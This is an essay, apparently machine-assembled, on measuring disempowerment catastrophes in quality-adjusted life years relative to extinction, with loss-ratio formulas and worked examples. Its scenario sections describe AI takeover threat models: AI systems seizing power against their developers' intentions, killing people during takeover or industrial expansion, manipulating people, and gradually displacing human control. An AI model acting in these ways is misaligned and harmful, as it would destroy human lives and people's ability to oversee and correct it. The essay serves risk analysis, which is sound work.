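# Valuing catastrophes that leave people alive but disempowered, in quality-adjusted life years relative to extinction

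## What is being measured, and the formula for comparing it with extinction

Some catastrophes would kill everyone, while others would leave people alive but permanently take away their power over what happens to them and their descendants. Researchers who study the largest risks to humanity, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), worry about both kinds, and a precaution against one can make the other more likely. Comparing them is partly a problem of measurement. If everyone died, humanity would lose its entire future. The loss if everyone instead lived on, along with the generations after them, under rulers they could never remove could be a tenth of that, most of it, or conceivably more than all of it.

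An answer needs a unit that registers both how long people live and how good their lives are. Health economists already have one.

### The quality-adjusted life year

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a quality weight. A year in full health has a weight of 1, a year that is only as good as being dead has a weight of 0, and a year in a condition that people consider worse than death has a negative weight. Two years at a weight of 0.5 equal one QALY.

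Health services have limited budgets and use the QALY to compare treatments that do different kinds of good, such as a drug that extends life and one that relieves pain without extending it. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to fund, divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces. It then compares the result with a threshold, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026.

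The briefing's example is a 55-year-old woman with a long-term illness. Untreated, she would live three more years at a weight of 0.61, or 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment gains her 3.02. Of that gain, 1.08 QALYs come from improving her first three years by 0.36 each, and 1.94 come from the two added years. The total puts better years and extra years on one scale. Comparing disempowerment with extinction requires the same kind of scale, since extinction removes years and disempowerment makes the remaining years worse (and may remove some as well).

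The medical weights cannot be used unchanged. NICE recommends a questionnaire that asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on surveys of how the public values different states of health turns the answers into a weight. A healthy and untroubled subject of a permanent dictatorship could report no problems on any of the five and score 1, so the calculation would show no loss. To use QALYs for political catastrophes, an analyst has to extend the weight from health to quality of life as a whole, including whatever freedom contributes to it. The analyst also needs weights below 0. The short definition in NICE's glossary mentions only scores from 0 to 1, but POST explains that scores in actual use can go below 0. The published literature appears to contain no accepted weight for permanent disempowerment.

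### Existential catastrophe: extinction or lost value

Philosophers have approached the same comparison by asking which events belong in the worst class of disasters. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop well. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

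Both definitions group disempowerment with extinction but don't specify how the two compare. Bostrom's most severe category, "crushing", covers death and also a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, similarly classes death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as "terminal" outcomes for one person. Most people would not regard a life sentence and death as equally bad, so a shared category doesn't show how much two outcomes differ. Ord comes closer to a number when he says that the dystopia has little or no value, but this is part of his description of the case, so an oppressive world that kept half the value of a free one would fit it badly.

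Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a story to show why catastrophe should not be defined only by extinction, even though extinction is easy to recognise. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. A definition based on extinction dates the catastrophe to the eruption, although most of the damage came with the takeover.

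Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that extinction and a collapse in value can each happen without the other, so the two kinds of definition classify some events differently. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level for ever, or a regime might keep most future people in very poor conditions. In both cases value collapses without extinction. The human species can also disappear without a collapse in value, if *Homo sapiens* evolves into successors who are just as intelligent and sentient and whose lives go well. Greaves therefore considers definitions that use extinction only as a benchmark, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value that painless, immediate extinction would destroy. She suggests a threshold of 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

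### Disempowerment and lock-in

In comparisons with extinction, disempowerment means that nearly all humans lose the power to shape their collective future. Two philosophers have worked out the idea in more detail, both with AI in mind.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three conditions. Domination means that someone else holds illegitimate power over people. The power must be illegitimate because a basketball coach also has power over players, with their consent and for their benefit, without disempowering them. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. A quality weight based on how people function and feel will reflect incapacitation far more readily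 than disenfranchisement, because incapacitation damages daily life directly, while a disenfranchised population could still have pleasant days.

Bales's disenfranchisement is also narrower than disempowerment in the sense above. It refers to a world where AI systems make the decisions and no human does, not even a dictator. Under a human dictator, humanity still steers itself through one person, but everybody else has lost control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes about the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans by AI, but the phrase "permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans" also fits a dictator's subjects. He adds that disempowerment doesn't require a single ruler. No one human governs the world, he points out, yet chimpanzees have no power over their fate. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position.

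Neither Bales nor Carlsmith treats disempowerment as bad by definition. Bales says that a cruel dictator losing control is different from the loss of democratic control. Carlsmith uses a separate premise, the last of six in his argument, to claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he limits that claim to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people against their will. Humanity might one day choose, wisely, to share power with such systems. Keeping the description of an outcome separate from the judgment of how good or bad it is helps with measurement.

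*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses "lock-in" for events after which some distribution of power, set of values or institutional arrangement becomes effectively permanent. Lock-in and disempowerment are hardest to value when they occur together, but they can occur separately. A military junta that falls after ten years disempowers people only temporarily, while a constitution that permanently protected free elections would be a lock-in that leaves people with power.

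### The loss ratio

Let V0 be the value of the baseline future, meaning the one that would have happened without the catastrophe. Let VD be the value of the disempowered future, and let extinction be worth 0. The loss ratio is then:

**L = (V0 − VD) / V0**

The numerator is the value lost through disempowerment, and the denominator is the value lost through extinction. Setting extinction at 0 is a convention about where to start counting. If we started elsewhere, so that extinction had some other value VX, the denominator would become V0 − VX and the ratio would stay the same. Greaves makes the same point about her own definition, which needs no absolute zero of value because it measures the value of humanity's future as a difference between two outcomes. Zero is also a natural choice when counting in QALYs, because after extinction there are no human life-years left to add up.

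Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe is nearly the same as setting a threshold on the loss ratio, L. She calls an event an existential catastrophe when it lowers expected value by more than a fraction α of the drop that extinction would cause. Dividing the first drop by the second gives L, so the test becomes L > α. The match is not exact because she starts from the expected value of the future as things stand, which already includes some chance of the catastrophe, while V0 assumes that the catastrophe does not happen. The difference is small when the catastrophe is unlikely.

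The table gives the possible readings, with invented values and a baseline future worth 100.

| Loss ratio | Value of the disempowered future | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (below 0) | 120 | Better than the baseline future |
| 0 | 100 | No loss |
| 0.4 (between 0 and 1) | 60 | A loss, but a smaller one than extinction |
| 1 | 0 | As bad as extinction |
| 1.5 (above 1) | −50 | Worse than extinction |

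Carlsmith discusses the possibility of a ratio below 0, though it may look absurd for a catastrophe. Someone might expect advanced minds to converge on good goals, or expect the AI systems that took over to have happy lives. Either belief raises VD, but the second does so only if the count includes AI systems, which a tally of human QALYs does not. Carlsmith is sceptical that intelligent systems would converge on good goals simply because those goals are right. At the other end of the table, "worse than extinction" means worse than the painless extinction Greaves uses as a benchmark. A real extinction could involve a great deal of suffering first, and a fair comparison with a particular extinction scenario would have to count that suffering.

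All these values are expected values, or averages over the ways a future might go, weighted by probability. Greaves explains why with the case of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best future still open to humanity has barely changed, so a measure based only on the best case would show almost no loss. To illustrate with invented values, suppose that the dictatorship keeps 20% of the baseline value if it lasts, and that a successful revolt would restore all of it. Then VD is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8, and the loss ratio is about 0.79.

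The probabilities in this average should also reflect the regime's real prospects. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly become unremovable, but the population still reasonably hopes for liberation. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover and treats a later discovery of the truth as evidence that the loss had already happened. Hope may make life under the regime more bearable, and the quality weight should include that effect, but it should not raise the estimated probability of escape.

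### When the benchmark fails

The formula works only if V0 is positive. If V0 is 0, it divides by zero. If V0 is negative, the ratio has the wrong sign. For example, with a baseline of −10 and a disempowered future of −30, disempowerment makes matters worse by 20, but the ratio is −2, which would count as an improvement in the table. A V0 just above zero is also a problem, because even a modest loss then produces an enormous ratio.

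Greaves names several serious positions that make V0 small or negative. People who give strong priority to preventing suffering may see little to regret in an early end to humanity, and some writers think that the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the good in human lives. It is less clear what person-affecting views, which count only what happens to people who already exist, imply about extinction. Greaves observes that people who hold such views can still regard permanent totalitarianism as a vast catastrophe, but would need a different benchmark to say how vast. They could, for instance, report the difference V0 − VD in QALYs, without comparing it with extinction.

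### Taking the value of a future apart

In QALYs the value of a future is a product of three quantities: the number of people who live in it (N), the average number of years each of them lives (Y), and the average quality weight of those years (q). So V = N × Y × q, and the loss ratio becomes:

**L = 1 − (ND / N0) × (YD / Y0) × (qD / q0)**

Suppose a regime leaves the number of people and the length of their lives unchanged but lowers the average weight from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss ratio is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. If the regime also halves the number of people who will ever live, the ratio rises to two thirds, even though the average weight is still 0.6. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot, because two analysts who agree about what life is like under the regime can reach very different ratios if they expect different populations or count different people.

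Multiplying and adding in this way assumes, as Bostrom explicitly does in his own simplified framework, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that the value of a life does not depend on when it takes place or on whether the person already exists. He also expects that future lives could be considerably better than the average life today, an improvement that a medical scale stopping at 1 cannot represent. An analyst who shares his expectation has to allow weights above 1 in the baseline future, which raises the loss ratio of any regime that prevents the improvement.

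### Why anyone needs the number

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where the right choice depends on how bad a permanent loss of value is relative to extinction. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, though far less than full disempowerment, and lower the value of civilization by 5% at every future time. If a future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. The government would be worth having only if the permanent loss were below 1%.

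A policy that lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of disempowerment by *b* breaks even when a = L × b. For example, a policy that removes one percentage point of extinction risk and adds two points of disempowerment risk reduces the total expected loss if L is below 0.5 and increases it if L is above 0.5. A government that adopts this policy to reduce the total expected loss implicitly assumes that L is below 0.5.

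Bostrom's rule of thumb, which does not require this estimate, is that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe of any kind. In practice, this treats every such catastrophe as equally bad. That is reasonable if almost all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they are not, and one of its examples is a dictator whose rule never ends. The resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. If that is right, disempowerment alone does not determine the loss ratio, and an estimate has to start with the details of a particular regime.

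## Describing the outcome before putting a number on it

The word "disempowerment" covers both people who live comfortably under rulers who ignore them and people who live in terror of torture, and no single quality weight could fit both.

Related terms are used just as loosely. People who work on AI often share estimates of the probability of "doom", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include wider outcomes. "Disempowerment" can also mean something far milder than permanently losing control of civilization. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, uses "situational disempowerment" for cases where relying on a chatbot leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own.

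Knowing that humanity has permanently and collectively lost control still leaves most facts about the outcome open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future along three dimensions: whether humans survive, how much of civilization still works, and how much agency people have, meaning their practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise arrangements. A death toll is not enough to rank a future in which a large, healthy population has no agency against one in which a disaster kills most people but leaves the survivors free to rebuild. The paper represents agency as a number between 0 and 1, but warns that the scale is uncalibrated and does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

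### A checklist

An analyst who wants a loss ratio needs more detail than three dimensions provide. A usable description covers at least these points:

- Deaths during the transition: how many people die while power changes hands.
- Material conditions: what people have to eat and where they live, and whether the rulers can cut off the supply.
- Health and lifespan, including any medical progress the rulers allow.
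- Personal liberty: whether people choose their own work, partners, home and opinions, and whether they may have children.
- Collective self-government: which decisions people still make together, and whether any human holds power above that level.
- Pluralism: whether different religions, cultures and ways of life can continue side by side.
- The ability to correct mistakes: whether people can find out that something has gone wrong and change it.
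- The share of resources left to humans, on Earth and eventually beyond it.
- The treatment of dissenters.

Deaths and lifespans affect the number of life-years directly. So does the share of resources, since it limits how many people can ever live. Most of the other points affect the quality weight, and the ability to correct mistakes also affects how likely people are to regain control.

Dissenters need their own entry because an average can hide them. If 99% of people live at a weight of 0.8 and 1% are in prison camps at −0.5, the average is still 0.787. But the camps may also keep everyone else quiet, which would reduce the whole population's liberty, so the 0.8 may be too high.

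It also helps to record what the rulers do separately from what they could do. Bales notes that, on one influential account of domination, rulers dominate people if they can control them illegitimately, even if they never do. Two regimes with the same powers could therefore differ enormously in what daily life is like.

### AI rule with comfortable lives

In the mildest of the four outcomes described here, AI systems hold all the power and look after people well. Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, considers this a likely result if companies stay on their present course and soon build AI that can develop technology without human help. His argument begins with why the strong have treated the weak badly. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them, and he sees a similar pattern in the treatment of conquered peoples. AI systems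 far more capable than any human would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to cause misery as a by-product of extracting it. Keeping people alive and comfortable would use almost none of the systems' resources.

Even if keeping humanity alive took very few resources, the systems would do it only if they cared at least slightly about people. Nesov compares this level of concern to what people would probably feel for a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which they would not let die out if saving it took trivial effort and posed no risk. Training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to instil good values, might produce that much concern.

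People in this scenario lose nearly everything beyond a comfortable life. Nesov estimates that an expanding civilization could reach about 4 billion galaxies, of which humanity's descendants would receive a tiny fraction. Such a small share would limit how far individuals could develop and, in the very distant future, how long they could live. The value of what they lose depends on which future is used as the baseline.

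Readers of the post questioned whether the scenario was stable. One argued that comfortable powerlessness would require AI systems' concern for humans to fall within a narrow range, because with slightly less concern people would die out, and with slightly more they would get a real share of power. Another pointed out that systems in a hurry might convert the biosphere into computing hardware before providing for people. Nesov grants that minimal concern is a necessary premise. He also describes a less generous system that lets everyone now alive die and preserves humanity only by recreating it later from genetic data and internet archives.

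Bales argues that AI systems strong enough to seize power, but still dependent on human labour or threatened by human resistance, would have a motive to control people that far stronger systems would lack. Life could therefore be harsher in the early years than later, although Bales also thinks that trade might serve such systems better than force. Nesov makes a good case that keeping people comfortable would take few resources, but a weaker case that it is likely, since it depends on AI systems having a concern for humans that nobody knows how to guarantee.

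How much ordinary people would lose depends on the form disempowerment takes. Most people already have almost no influence over their governments, let alone over civilization, and one vote among millions rarely decides anything. This is a reason to doubt any quality weight that assumes the average person has a great deal of control today. Under one form of disempowerment, human civilization might go on developing in its own direction but be unable to reach the stars. Under another, AI systems might shape civilization to their own tastes and manipulate the people in it. Only the first resembles the position of an ordinary citizen now, and even that citizen lives in a world where people can remove some rulers and repeal some laws.

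### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of its output, and every state has needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

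The process begins when AI does people's work better and more cheaply than they do. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As wages disappear, most people lose their power as consumers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens, much like some governments with large oil revenues today.

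Culture also loses a safeguard against harmful ideologies. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed humans.

These losses then reinforce one another. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Remedies can also backfire. For example, if a government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, it prevents poverty but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. By the end, humans cannot meaningfully command resources or influence what happens.

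Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to write and interpret the laws. They compare human culture in this scenario to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, and the process could plausibly end in extinction. A single loss ratio for "gradual disempowerment" would therefore have to cover outcomes ranging from a small loss in daily life to a total loss.

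*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, doubts that every human would lose power. If AI does all the work, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. The critique guesses that, if developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what they intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be a very good outcome.

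The tenfold figure is only a guess, but the point about owners is strong, and Kulveit and colleagues do not fully answer it. If a few thousand people at the top keep their power, how they use it matters a great deal to the average quality weight, even though they are too few to change it much directly.

### Dictatorship and deliberate cruelty

Past dictators relied on soldiers and police who could refuse orders, and they had to fear revolt. A permanent dictatorship run by people would have to overcome both limits, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could weaken them. Automated forces do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and mass surveillance could allow a government to stop unrest before it spreads. AI administrators do not build rival centres of power if the ruler controls them. How long such a regime would last is a separate question. While it lasts, the ruler needs people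 to obey but does not need them to suffer, so obedient subjects could be well fed and healthy. Most of the loss would be in liberty, self-government and the treatment of dissenters.

A deliberately cruel regime inflicts suffering as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Nesov's argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to rulers who are indifferent or mildly kind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, mentions that AI could lead to such an outcome if someone harmed humans to carry out a threat against others who care about them, and the result would probably be worse than death. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to harm people. A human ruler, however, might harm them out of hatred or ideology.

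When cruelty makes life worse than being dead, longer lives and larger populations also increase the loss instead of reducing it. Suppose the baseline weight is 0.9 and a cruel regime lowers it to −0.3 without changing the number of people or how long they live. The loss ratio is 1 + 0.3/0.9, or about 1.33. If the victims live only half as long, the ratio falls to about 1.17 because they endure fewer years that are worse than being dead.

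The table applies the checklist to the four outcomes. Much of the content for comfortable AI rule and gradual loss comes from Nesov and from Kulveit and colleagues. The remaining entries are illustrative assumptions that another analyst could reasonably change.

| | Comfortable AI rule | Gradual loss of influence | Surveillance dictatorship | Deliberately cruel regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the transition | Anywhere from almost none to most people | Few at first | From a bloodless coup to a world war | Perhaps few, if the rulers want victims |
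| Material conditions | Good | Rising at first, with possible poverty later | Adequate for the obedient | Deprivation as punishment |
| Health and lifespan | Possibly far better than today | Better while people can pay | Close to today's | Injury and constant fear, perhaps in long lives |
| Personal liberty | Wide in private life, without access to dangerous technology | Formally intact | Little freedom of speech, travel or association | None that is secure |
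| Collective self-government | Local matters at most | Elections with little effect | None outside the ruling group | None outside the ruling group |
| Pluralism | Many ways of life | Human cultures at the margins | Approved ways of life only | Persecution of whole groups |
| Ability to correct mistakes | Within private and local life | Shrinking over time | Rulers only | Rulers only |
| Share of resources left to humans | A tiny sliver | Falling towards zero | Nearly all, under the rulers' control | Nearly all, under the rulers' control |
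| Treatment of dissenters | Indifference or containment | Indifference, with early prevention of unrest | Early detection and punishment | Torture |

### How many people would survive a takeover

Disempowerment differs from extinction because it leaves survivors, so the number of deaths can dominate the comparison. Greenblatt considers a takeover in which AI systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He guesses that, in expectation, about 50% of the people then alive would die in such a takeover, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

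Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AI systems build so much that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. People would die as a side effect unless the systems had some motive to spare them. A small motive could be enough, because sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take up well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive, either because they cared a little or because someone else offered them something in return. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not suffice, for instance because the systems were impatient or racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough. After some further adjustments, he puts the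 risk of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

The takeover itself could also kill people, since mass killing might make it more likely to succeed. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He also gives a 4% chance that AI systems cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing.

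One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending slightly on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means enough concern to make the small sacrifice required when the decision comes up. This clarifies the argument but makes it depend more on the 85% figure, and he says he ran out of time to discuss his reasons for that figure.

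The relevant death rate for valuing disempowerment is the one in futures where humanity survives, which Greenblatt puts at around 35%. The 50% figure is too high because half of it comes from futures with no survivors. If an analyst counts only people alive at the takeover, and the survivors live as long as they otherwise would have but at a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the loss ratio with no deaths is one third. With 35% dead, it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.6/0.9, or about 0.57. The average also covers a wide range of outcomes, since Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself might kill most people or almost no one.

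His definition of death is also unusually broad. It includes changing people so drastically without their informed consent that they become someone else, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It also includes copying a mind into a computer if the person would object on reflection. An analyst who uses his death rate and also gives these altered people a quality weight counts them twice.

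Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change anyone's actions, partly because humanity would lose most of its long-run future either way. That is reasonable if we count everyone who might ever live, but if we count only people alive today, the valuation depends mostly on whether 25% or 90% of them die.

### How descriptions mislead

People can end up judging a whole class of outcomes by one vivid image. *On visions of a good future for humanity* contrasts a violent, total takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films with one so gradual that people barely notice it. Someone picturing the films will rate disempowerment as about as bad as extinction, or worse, while someone picturing a well-loved pet may see hardly any loss. Academic writing can have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under absolute economic disempowerment to cattle on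 an industrial farm, housed and fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits the lack of control, but it also suggests slaughter, which is not part of the relative form of their scenario. Rating several fully described outcomes separately before averaging makes it less likely that a single image will determine the result.

A less visible problem arises when a description omits facts and respondents fill them in differently. Suppose a survey describes a future in which "AI systems make all the important decisions and everyone has a comfortable life". One respondent assumes that people can still marry, argue, worship and raise children as they like, and gives it a weight of 0.8. Another assumes that the systems limit births and sedate troublemakers, and gives it 0.4. Against a baseline of 0.9, with equal populations and lifespans, the loss ratios are about 0.11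 and 0.56. The two respondents may have identical values, but their answers would look like a deep moral disagreement. An analyst can check for this by specifying the missing facts and asking again, then changing one fact at a time. The limit on births needs particular care because it affects both how good people's lives are and how many people will ever live.

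## Whose life-years count, and which future has been lost

A regime that limits births takes no life-years from people who are already alive, but it may prevent most of the lives that would have followed. Those lives could be a small part of the loss or nearly all of it, depending on whose life-years are counted. This choice and the choice of baseline future can each change a loss ratio more than any quality weight between 0 and 1.

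The narrowest count includes only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that they have an average of 40 years left. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. On these figures, people now alive would lose about 320 billion life-years to extinction, or 288 billion QALYs at an average weight of 0.9.

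This count follows the person-affecting view, so it excludes children born after a dictatorship begins. If a dictatorship began today and people kept their ordinary lifespans, nearly everyone in the count would be dead within a century. A dictatorship that lasts a hundred years would therefore cause almost the same loss as one that lasts a million. Permanence matters on this view only if people now alive could live for a very long time, which is the possibility Bostrom's paper explores.

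### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom asks when building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be worthwhile if we counted only the interests of existing people. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

In his simplest model the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

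**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%.

A second version adds quality weights. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and let q0 and q1 be the quality weights. The launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

**x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)**

Making life twice as good raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years already make up most of the total. The length of those lives matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33% if quality stayed the same and 67% if it doubled.

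Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that gives existing people the most life-years is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]**

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the formula gives a wait of nearly nine years, after which the remaining risk is about 32%. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the deaths in the meantime would outweigh the added safety.

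In all these calculations the catastrophe is death. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, whose goals conflict with human interests, could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction, because people might survive. On his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. He does not estimate how long the survivors would live or how good their lives would be.

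### Adding survivors to the model

Bostrom's model has no separate outcome for disempowerment, so the extension that follows is not his. Suppose a launch leads to extinction with probability x, to disempowerment with probability y, and otherwise to success. Under disempowerment, people live LD more years on average at a weight of qD, with anyone who dies in the takeover included in the average as zero years. If life today and life after success both have a weight of 1, the launch raises expected QALYs for existing people when:

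**(1 − x − y) × 1,400 + y × qD × LD > 40**

Suppose disempowerment is the only way to fail, so that x is 0. If people live out their ordinary 40 years at half quality, each gets 20 QALYs and the tolerable probability of disempowerment is 98.6%. If they live 1,400 years at half quality, each gets 700 QALYs, which is more than the 40 they would have had without a launch, so even certain disempowerment passes the test. Bostrom's suggestion of 100% therefore requires survivors to have far longer or far better lives than people have now, and an AI system that cares only slightly about humans might not provide either.

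A regime that makes life worse than death reverses this. At a weight of −0.5, 1,400 years come to −700 QALYs, and the tolerable probability of disempowerment falls to 65%. At −1 it is 49%, about half the threshold for extinction. Critics of the paper have objected that it includes ordinary lives, very long lives and death but omits outcomes such as inescapable servitude. This is a good objection because medicine that can keep people young for centuries can also keep victims alive for centuries, though how much it matters depends on how likely such cruelty is.

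The loss ratio also affects how long it is worth waiting. If L is the loss from disempowerment relative to extinction, measured against a successful launch, then L × p0 replaces p0 in the formula for the best wait. With L at 0.5, a 50% risk of disempowerment has the same effect as a 25% risk of extinction, and the best wait falls from nearly nine years to zero. A government that adopted the nine-year wait without asking whether people would survive the failure would be assuming that L is 1.

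### The same regime against two baselines

The harm of living at half quality depends on what people would have had instead. The table compares two regimes with two baselines, giving ordinary life a weight of 1 in both.

| Life under the regime | QALYs per person | Loss ratio if people would otherwise have had 40 years | Loss ratio if people would otherwise have had 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
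| Half quality for 40 years | 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Half quality for 1,400 years | 700 | −16.5 | 0.5 |

A ratio of −16.5 (1 − 700/40) means that existing people gain 16.5 times as much as they would lose from extinction. Compared with a good future of 1,400 years, the same lives lose half the value (1 − 700/1,400 = 0.5). If lifespans stay at 40 years and the baseline weight is 1, lowering the regime's weight from 1 to 0 raises the ratio only from 0 to 1.

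The right baseline depends on the decision. A government choosing whether to allow superintelligence at all should use the 40 good years that people will have if it refuses. If superintelligence is coming anyway and the government can only make the launch safer, the baseline should be the 1,400 good years that follow a successful launch. When nobody knows which future would have happened, the baseline is an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. With even odds, V0 is 720 QALYs per person, and the ratio is about 0.97 for the short half-quality lives and 0.03 for the long ones.

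Forty years may also be too low even without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that longer waits would be justified if treatments for ageing arrived some other way. If ordinary medical progress gave existing people another 100 years on average, the −16.5 in the table would become −6.

The large negative ratio also depends on giving distant years full weight. Some of Bostrom's calculations apply a discount of 3% a year, on the assumption that people care less about later years. At that rate, a life with a yearly death risk of m is worth 1/(m + 0.03), so an ordinary remaining life is worth 18.2 discounted years and a 1,400-year life is worth 32.6. At half quality, the long life is worth only 16.3, which makes it a loss compared with the ordinary life, with a ratio of 0.10. The 3% discount also lowers the threshold for extinction risk in the simple model from 97% to 44%. The ratio changes sign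 at a discount rate of about 2.4%, and Bostrom runs his models at rates above and below that. An analyst who uses very long lifespans should therefore report results with and without a discount.

Someone might instead hold that a life is complete at about 70 years, so that the extra centuries add little and the gain in the table nearly vanishes. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with age. He mentions hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their answers show that old people want to go on living, but they are weaker evidence of how much anyone would value a ninth century.

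### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper for considering only people alive today, and for measuring their wellbeing while mostly ignoring their preferences. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but he expects it roughly to cancel out, since an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. Haggstrom replies that this covers only concern for other living people. He also cares about future generations, and the model leaves out that preference even though he is alive today.

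The objection shows that a count limited to existing people can still include the future. If most people alive today want humanity to continue and to govern itself, both extinction and disempowerment frustrate that wish, and a broader person-affecting count would include the loss. Those who doubt that the wish is strong point to falling birth rates and low government spending on the distant future, while others point to nuclear waste rules that cover centuries. Neither kind of evidence separates concern for humanity's future from the many other things that affect budgets and family size.

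Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's thresholds. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers weak support for this view. In its authors' informal polls, people generally would not take a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The paper adds that a simple desire not to die might explain the answers.

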